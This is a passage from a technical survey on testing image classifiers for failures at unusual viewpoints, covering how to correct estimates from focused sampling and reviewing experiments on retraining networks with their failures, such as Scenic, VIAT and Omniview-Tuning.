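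The following table compares three ways of using 200 tests. The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimate in percentage points.

| Tests inside / outside | Expected failures | Raw rate | Reweighted estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 / 180 (random) | 10 | 4.8% | not needed | 1.5 |
| 150 / 50 | 46 | 23% | 4.8% | 1.8 |
| 53 / 147 | 19 | 9.4% | 4.8% | 1.2 |

The 150/50 plan finds the most failures but gives a less precise estimate than plain random sampling. The 53/147 plan gives the most precise estimate and still finds twice as many failures as random sampling, so moderate focus can serve both purposes if the tester plans for it.

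The correction works only if the scenes within each region are a random sample of it. A tester who draws the boundary around known failures and then counts those failures will overestimate the region's failure rate, so the estimate needs fresh images. The weights must also match the intended use. With the same classifier, a robot whose camera is above the mug 40% of the time would have a failure rate of 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 13.2%.

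A ranked list can't be corrected this way. If the tester labels only the 500 most suspicious images, the others have no chance of being selected, so the estimate requires a separate random sample.

*Predicting the Reliability of an Image Classifier under Image Distortion* (Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of how much a guided search can change the proportions. The researchers rotated, shifted, rescaled, darkened and added rain to images, and called a combination of settings "reliable" if accuracy stayed above a chosen threshold. Reliable combinations were rare because the distortions were often severe. On CIFAR-10, random sampling found 27 in 600 attempts, or 4.5%. A search guided by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts accuracy at untested settings and how uncertain each prediction is, found 130, or about 22%.

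Treating 22% as the share of reliable settings would make the classifier look almost five times as dependable as random sampling suggests, because the search was designed to find successes. Nguyen and colleagues instead used the search to collect enough examples of reliable and unreliable settings to train a program that predicts whether the classifier will be reliable at a new setting. A tester can use the same search to find failures by reversing one term in its formula.

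### Using one model's failures to test another

Focused test sets take work to build, so testers may want to reuse them on other models. But a set built from one model's failures can make comparisons very unfair to that model. Suppose classifiers A and B each fail on 10% of scenes, and their errors are unrelated. On a test set made of A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores about 90%. On a set made of B's failures, the scores are reversed. If A and B share half of their errors, B scores 50% on A's failures and still looks much better than A, even though they are equally accurate overall.

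Choosing the images with a third model is fairer, but it can still favour models that are unlike it. Images that one model gets wrong are also harder for other models to some extent, since the five networks in Ollikka and colleagues' test did much worse on the pictures that EfficientNet had mislabelled. Because models agree more about accidental viewpoints than about other unusual views, the images that several models mislabel may include many that people could not recognize either.

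To measure whether failures transfer, a tester needs the second model's error rate both on scenes where the first model failed and on scenes where it succeeded. A high error rate on the first set alone doesn't show that failures transfer. In the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, but it also misclassified almost as large a share of random poses.

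The similar result for ResNet-50 is no more informative without its error rate on other poses. The result for YOLOv3 is better evidence of transfer, because YOLOv3 failed much more often on poses that Inception-v3 got wrong than on poses that Inception-v3 confidently got right.

The specific wrong label transfers between models less well than the failure itself. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would produce less agreement, but a tester can't count on a second model to label the mug a bucket just because the first one did.

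A pose that causes a classifier to fail on one object may also cause it to fail on others. Alcorn and colleagues varied two rotation angles for 15 four-wheeled vehicles and found that in 83% of the poses, Inception-v3 mislabelled all 15. If each vehicle failed independently in 97% of poses, the typical rate for random poses, all 15 would fail in only about 63%. The comparison is rough because the 97% comes from a wider range of poses, but it suggests that a pose that makes the classifier mislabel a fire truck is worth trying on a bus.

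Testing a new version of a model raises the same difficulty as testing a different model. Images that the old version got wrong can show whether those faults remain, but the tester also needs a fresh search and a random sample to check whether the new version fails on scenes that the old one handled correctly.

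## Whether retraining on failures improves robustness

Suppose a search has found 200 pictures in which the classifier calls a mug a bucket. The tester knows the right name for each picture, so an obvious next step is to add them to the training set with the label "coffee mug" and train the network again. This will make the classifier more robust only if three things are true:

1. The failures represent a wider class, such as mugs seen from above, and are not 200 unrelated accidents.
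2. Training can correct them without causing errors elsewhere.
3. The correction carries over to new views, to mugs the network has never seen, and to real photographs.

The evidence is strongest for new views of objects used in training. It is mixed for new objects and weak for photographs.

### What a fair test needs

The 200 failures are a poor test of the retrained network, because almost any change to a model will appear to improve it on a test set built from its own failures. Even retraining on the original data with new random starting weights could correct many of the 200 errors without teaching the network anything more about mugs.

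Extra pictures may also help just because there are more of them. Here are invented error rates on random views of new mugs:

| Training set | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 10% |
| Original plus 1,000 random views | 7% |
| Original plus 1,000 failures | 6% |

Random views, which require no search, achieve 3 of the 4 points of improvement between the first and last rows, so comparing only those rows would overstate the benefit of the failures. The control should therefore contain an equal number of extra images, chosen without regard to the model's predictions.

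After retraining, the tester also has to search for failures again, with the same number of renders, because the failures may have moved to other views. Testing on held-out objects (those not used in training) shows whether the network has learned about mugs in general or only about one particular mug, and testing on photographs shows whether what it learned applies only to renders.

None of the main retraining experiments clearly meets all these conditions:

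| Experiment | Unselected images as a control | New search after retraining | Held-out objects | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scenic* | Yes, equal number | No | No | No |
| Dreossi and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Madan and colleagues, artificial data | No | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Alcorn and colleagues | No | Random poses instead | Yes, 7 | Ordinary ImageNet only |
| Ruan and colleagues | Yes, random views | Unclear | Yes, about 100 | Yes |

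### Overlapping cars and close cars

The experiments in *Scenic* have the best control for the amount of data, because the researchers replaced training images instead of adding them. They began with 5,000 street scenes from a video game and trained squeezeDet, the driving detector from the earlier tests. They expected it to have trouble when one car partly hides another, so they wrote a short program to generate such scenes and swapped 250 of them into the training set. These are the averages over eight training runs, in per cent:

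| Test images | Precision, original | Precision, 5% replaced | Recall, original | Recall, 5% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping cars | 62.8 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 67.3 |
| Ordinary game scenes | 72.9 | 73.1 | 37.1 | 37.0 |

If the published spreads are standard deviations over the eight runs, the 6-point gain in precision is about two and a half times its standard error. The gain in recall is about equal to its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Performance on ordinary scenes did not change.

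The same program produced the added images and the overlapping test images, while the other training images came from a different source. Some of the gain may therefore come from the detector getting used to the program's pictures. A further experiment avoids this problem by generating both kinds of image with Scenic. Each training set had 1,000 images, and only the proportion of overlapping cars changed:

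| Share of overlapping scenes in training | Recall, overlapping cars | Recall, ordinary two-car scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.1 | 95.7 |
| 10% | 86.9 | 96.2 |
| 20% | 89.7 | 96.0 |
| 30% | 90.1 | 96.5 |

This is good evidence that training can correct a known weakness without harming performance elsewhere, at least within one kind of artificial image. But the researchers chose the hard case by thinking about driving, not by searching for failures, so they already knew what wider class it belonged to.

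They also tried starting from one failure, the picture of a single car that squeezeDet had reported as three. Their earlier tests had suggested that the car's closeness to the camera was part of the cause. They replaced 400 of 4,000 training images in three different ways and tested the detector on 400 ordinary generated scenes:

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 92.7 |
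| Cropped, mirrored and blurred copies of the failure | 78.7 | 92.1 |
| New scenes with a close car | 87.4 | 91.6 |
| New scenes with a close car at a shallow angle | 84.0 | 92.1 |

The copies made the detector worse, and the broadest class helped most. The benefit seems to depend on which class the tester thinks the failure belongs to. The differences are uncertain, though, because the researchers don't report the spread between training runs for these results. In the first overlap experiment, the spread in precision was 2 to 6 points.

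### Repeated rounds of search and retraining

Dreossi and colleagues also retrained squeezeDet, using their own program for pasting cars onto road photographs. They started with 1,500 training images and usually added 750 failures. As a control, they cropped, mirrored or blurred half of the original images. The test images were other failures of the original detector, found by a mixture of search methods:

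| Added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1 | 76.3 |
| Altered copies | 69.9 | 81.4 |
| 750 failures from random sampling | 77.0 | 88.2 |
| 750 failures from a Halton sequence | 79.8 | 88.3 |
| 250 images guided by the error table | 76.6 | 88.1 |

The failures helped more than the altered copies, and 250 images chosen with an error table did about as well as 750 random failures. The experiment lacks a comparison with 750 ordinary images from the same program. Only about 1% of the program's random images caused failures, so such a set would contain about eight failures. Without this comparison, the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing failures from the benefit of adding more pasted cars and roads.

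The researchers then repeated the process, each time searching for new failures of the best retrained detector. The first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26. They stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. If each round aimed for the same number of failures and ran tests at the same speed, the failure rate had fallen to about 43% of its original level by the second round, 23% by the third and less than 12% by the fourth. The longer searches are better evidence of robustness than the scores on old failures, because they show that new failures had become harder to find.

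Some of the earlier corrections did not last. The best detector from the first round had 82% precision on a test set of first-round failures. After the third round, three of the four detectors had between 71% and 75% precision on the same images. Precision on the ordinary test set stayed above 98% throughout, so a tester who checked only that set would have missed the decline.

#### A null result on artificial data

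Madan and colleagues found no benefit in a similar experiment that used their artificial data, with 100 numbers per point, instead of images. CMA-Search had a 100% success rate at finding errors in a network trained on 100,000 points. The rate was still 100% after the researchers added 20,000 of those errors to the training set and trained again.

The researchers had expected this result. The errors came from within the training distribution, so adding them was much like making the training set a fifth larger, and robustness takes far more data than that when each point consists of 100 numbers.

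The result may look worse than it is, because the search success rate could stay at 100% even if retraining had made errors near each point much rarer. Dreossi and colleagues measured how long failures took to find, which can show an improvement even when some failures remain. Their scenes also had only 14 settings, and many of the failures may have shared a cause. The two results are therefore compatible, but the null result is a reason not to assume that retraining on many failures will be enough to improve robustness.

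### From known objects to new ones

Alcorn and colleagues directly tested whether retraining helps with new objects. For each of their 30 traffic objects, they collected 1,350 renders that a classifier had confidently mislabelled, and trained AlexNet on 1,300 of them alongside the ImageNet photographs. They gave each object's mislabelled renders a new class, so the network had 1,030 classes instead of 1,000. In the test, they counted either the object's ordinary ImageNet label or its new one as correct.

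They then drew a million random poses of each training object and did the same for seven held-out objects. Each held-out object belonged to the same class as one of the training objects. These are the typical error rates:

| Errors | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Held-out objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| Training objects, confident errors only | 87.8% | 1.9% |
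| Held-out objects, confident errors only | 48.2% | 33.3% |

The network had learned to recognise the training objects in almost any pose, but it still failed on most poses of a different bus or truck. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 56.5%, about what AlexNet usually achieves, so adding the extra classes hardly reduced it.

Even the small gain on held-out objects may have little to do with shape. Every render had the same plain grey background, and Alcorn and colleagues warn that the network may have used it to recognise that a picture belonged to one of the 30 new classes. Choosing at random among those 30 would then give about 3% accuracy. The retrained network reached 10.8%, so it had learned something more, though not much.

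The experiment is also a weak test of whether retraining on failures works better than retraining on random poses. AlexNet mislabelled 99.67% of random poses before retraining, so a random sample would have consisted almost entirely of failures.

A more likely reason for the poor result is that each class had only one training object. A network trained on only one fire truck, even from every side, can't learn which details are common to fire trucks in general. Madan and colleagues, by comparison, trained on rendered images showing evenly spread views of about 500 objects in 11 categories, or roughly 45 per category. Their ResNet18 correctly labelled 75% of new images of those objects and 70% of images of new objects. Their vision transformer scored 58% and 59%.

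The two experiments differ in many ways, including the number of classes, so this comparison is not conclusive. It does suggest that a tester with 10,000 extra renders should spread them over many mugs. However, good results on new objects do not rule out failures under small camera changes, for which the same ResNet18 had a search success rate of 71%.

### Training against a search for bad viewpoints

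Ruan and colleagues built a larger collection, called IM3D, with ten digital objects in each of 100 ImageNet classes. They used 90% of the objects for training and held out the rest. Their method, Viewpoint-Invariant Adversarial Training (VIAT), alternates between finding bad viewpoints and training on them. It aims to solve

min_W Σ_i max_{p_i} { E_{v∼p_i}[L(f_W(R(v)), y_i)] + λ·H(p_i) }.

Here W is the network's weights, and i indexes the training objects. The inner part is the same objective that ViewFool maximizes, and the outer part changes the weights to reduce the loss at the camera positions the inner part finds.

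The training loop works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on photographs of the 100 classes, and a NeRF of each object to produce new views.
2. Run GMVFool, the search that learns several regions of bad viewpoints, for 50 steps on every training object.
3. In each later pass through the training data, choose one object per class and update its regions with 10 more steps against the current network.
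4. Draw viewpoints for each object, half the time from its own regions and half the time from those of another object in the same class.
5. Render the views, mix them with ImageNet photographs in a ratio of 1 to 32, and train on both with the correct labels.

The loop ran for 60 passes, so the speed of the search matters. According to the extended paper by Ruan and colleagues, the search takes about 3 minutes per object on one graphics processor, compared with 8 hours for the older ViewFool. At those rates, searching 900 objects takes 45 hours instead of 300 days.

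Updating one object per class saves more time, but most training views then come from a search against an older version of the network. Ruan and colleagues argue that the regions are wide enough to remain useful. They share regions between objects because different sofas, for example, tend to have similar bad viewpoints. Sharing also helps keep the views varied late in training, when the regions would otherwise narrow.

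#### Results on held-out objects

The researchers compared VIAT with training on common views and on random views of the same objects. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet photographs of the 100 classes and on viewpoints found by GMVFool:

| Extra training views | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, GMVFool | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, GMVFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.60 | 8.98 | 92.88 | 29.10 |
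| Common | 85.76 | 19.30 | 92.78 | 46.48 |
| Random | 85.82 | 33.52 | 92.78 | 67.34 |
| VIAT using ViewFool | 85.66 | 58.75 | 92.70 | 82.03 |
| VIAT using GMVFool | 85.70 | 59.61 | 92.56 | 83.13 |

Retraining on bad viewpoints clearly helped with new objects from known classes, and accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed. Retraining on random views, the control, produced about half of ResNet-50's gain and 70% of the vision transformer's. Searching for bad viewpoints added another 26 points for ResNet-50 and 16 for the vision transformer.

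The choice between GMVFool and ViewFool made only about 1 point of difference on GMVFool's viewpoints. With about 100 held-out objects, that could easily be chance.

The size of the remaining gain is harder to judge. It is unclear whether the researchers ran the search again for each retrained network. If they reused viewpoints that had fooled the original network, the original network's score of 8.98% was low partly because the test was selected that way. A new run of GMVFool would still test the retrained network against the kind of search used in its training, and a different search might find other weaknesses. Some of the viewpoints may also be accidental, in which case the network may have learned to guess a class from a thin strip of the object.

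#### Small moves from an ordinary view

Most of these results concern the worst viewpoints anywhere in a wide range. In their extended paper, Ruan and colleagues also measured stability around an ordinary view. Their method, ViewRS, moves the camera randomly around a starting position, classifies the resulting pictures and averages the answers. If the correct class has an average probability of p, the averaged answer cannot change for any camera move shorter than

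r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the size of the random moves and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, a probability of 0.85 gives a radius of about 0.10, and 0.93 gives about 0.15. A radius of 0.1 allows a turn of about 18° around the object if nothing else changes.

VIAT raised ResNet-50's average radius on the held-out objects from 0.105 to 0.150 and its certified accuracy from 41% to 77%. For ViT-B/16, the radius rose from 0.167 to 0.201 and certified accuracy from 78% to 94%. These results are some of the most relevant evidence for small scene changes. However, the guarantee covers an answer averaged over 1,000 rendered pictures, so the label may still flip for a robot that labels one picture at a time.

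#### Results on photographs

The gains were much smaller on images from other collections. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent, using only classes that overlap with the training classes:

| Collection | No extra views | Random views | VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 35.92 | 36.02 | 37.39 |
| ImageNet-R | 45.06 | 45.09 | 46.51 |
| OOWL | 51.41 | 51.24 | 52.13 |
| CO3D | 64.68 | 64.90 | 66.04 |
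| MIRO | 57.41 | 58.78 | 65.86 |

ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, so retraining should help there, but accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. It rose by the same amount on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, cartoons and other artistic depictions of objects. The improvement on ObjectNet may therefore have little to do with viewpoint.

MIRO is the exception, with a gain of 8.5 points, but it contains only 120 objects. On Objectron, a collection of videos of real objects, accuracy gains ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 points for cameras. Accuracy on mugs rose from 97.67% to 99.07%. The researchers report no random-view control for the videos.

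Retraining can carry over to real photographs and still raise average accuracy only slightly. If 3% of the photographs showed an object from a viewpoint that the network gets wrong, and retraining corrected half of those errors, accuracy would rise by 1.5 points. A gain that small could also mean that the network had mostly learned to handle rendered images. To find out which is true, a tester could photograph real objects in the positions found by the search, as Leclerc and colleagues did with a mug and a hammer.

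#### A benchmark that includes training objects

Ruan and colleagues also used GMVFool to make ImageNet-V+, a set of 100,000 images from bad viewpoints. VIAT raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on it from 11.80% to 75.49%, but this is weak evidence that VIAT helps with new objects. The images show all 1,000 objects in IM3D, so they appear to include the 900 or so used for training. If nine tenths of the images show training objects, a network could reach 75.49% by labelling 84% of those images correctly, even if it got every held-out object wrong.

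The starting score is also misleadingly low, because the researchers built the benchmark from viewpoints that a ViT-B/16 had trouble with. Swin-B, another vision transformer, started at 24.00% and rose to 79.25%.

However, ResNet-50 scored only 31.28% on familiar objects, up from 15.74%, although it had scored 59.61% on GMVFool viewpoints in the main experiment. The overlap can't explain that difference, so the two tests must differ in some other way.

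### Vision-language models

*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) applies viewpoint training to models that match images with text. It keeps most of a model's weights fixed and trains between 3% and 4% of them. These are the accuracies in per cent for three sizes of OpenCLIP, which had to choose class names without any task-specific training:

| Model | ImageNet, before | ImageNet, after | ImageNet-V+, before | ImageNet-V+, after |
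|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 37.1 | 59.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.6 | 69.7 | 44.2 | 61.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.2 | 77.3 | 53.2 | 69.8 |

After targeted training, the smallest model did better on unusual viewpoints than the largest model had before such training, even though the largest has nearly three times as many weights. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also rose slightly.

That rise of 1 to 2 points suggests that some of the benefit may come from extra training of any kind. The fair control would be to train the same weights for the same number of steps on random views. The gain on ImageNet-V+ would also be stronger evidence of improvement on new objects if none of its 1,000 objects appeared in the tuning data.

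A better image model may not be enough to fix a chatbot if, as Fan and colleagues argue, the main weakness is the component that passes image features to the language model. OpenCLIP has no such component when used as a classifier, so both findings can be true. *Omniview-Tuning* also covers image captioning and question answering by larger systems that contain its tuned image models, but the accuracies above do not measure how well those systems name objects.

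### Rewarding agreement between views

Retraining on failures gives the network the right name for each bad view. Another approach is to add a term to the loss that rewards it for giving the same answer to neighbouring views. For a picture with scene parameters θ and correct label y, the combined loss might be

−ln p_y(θ) + λ·D(p(θ)‖p(θ + Δθ)).

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities for the two views, and λ sets its weight. The second term doesn't require labels, so a developer could apply it to large amounts of unlabelled video.

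However, a model's predictions can be consistent and still be wrong. Ruan and colleagues define viewpoint invariance as identical predictions for any two views of an object. Model C from the ten-position arc meets that definition, even though it labeled the mug a bucket every time. VIAT avoids this problem because it trains with the correct labels.

The next table shows how the two terms can diverge. It gives the probability of "coffee mug" in each of two views, with the remaining probability assigned to "bucket". The label loss is the average of −ln p_y over both views.

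| Probability of "coffee mug" | Labels | Accuracy | Disagreement | Label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.30 | mug, bucket | 50% | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | bucket, bucket | 0% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 and 0.10 | bucket, bucket | 0% | 0 | 2.30 |
| 0.90 and 0.90 | mug, mug | 100% | 0 | 0.11 |

The agreement term scores the last three rows equally, although two of them are wrong in both views. Moving from the first row to the second removes the disagreement but makes the one correct label wrong, and even the label loss falls slightly. If training continues with labels, the label loss keeps pushing the network towards the last row, which the agreement term alone does not do.

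In Wani and colleagues' test with shifted images, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 went from wrong to right. A method that forced each shifted image to keep its original answer would remove all 1,312 changes, for a net gain of only 76 correct answers. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* aims for this kind of stability, even when the original answer is wrong.

Requiring agreement between views can also be too strict. If one view shows a painting from the front and the next shows it edge-on, a network can give the same confident answer to both only by guessing from a thin strip. A developer can reduce this risk by removing views in which people could not recognise the object, then applying the agreement term only to small scene changes.

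Ruan and colleagues contrast VIAT with methods that add a term to the loss rewarding agreement across views, but their main comparison does not include such a method. A direct test would compare three versions of the same network, trained on the same extra views with labels, with the agreement term, or with both. It would need to measure accuracy as well as flip rate on held-out objects.
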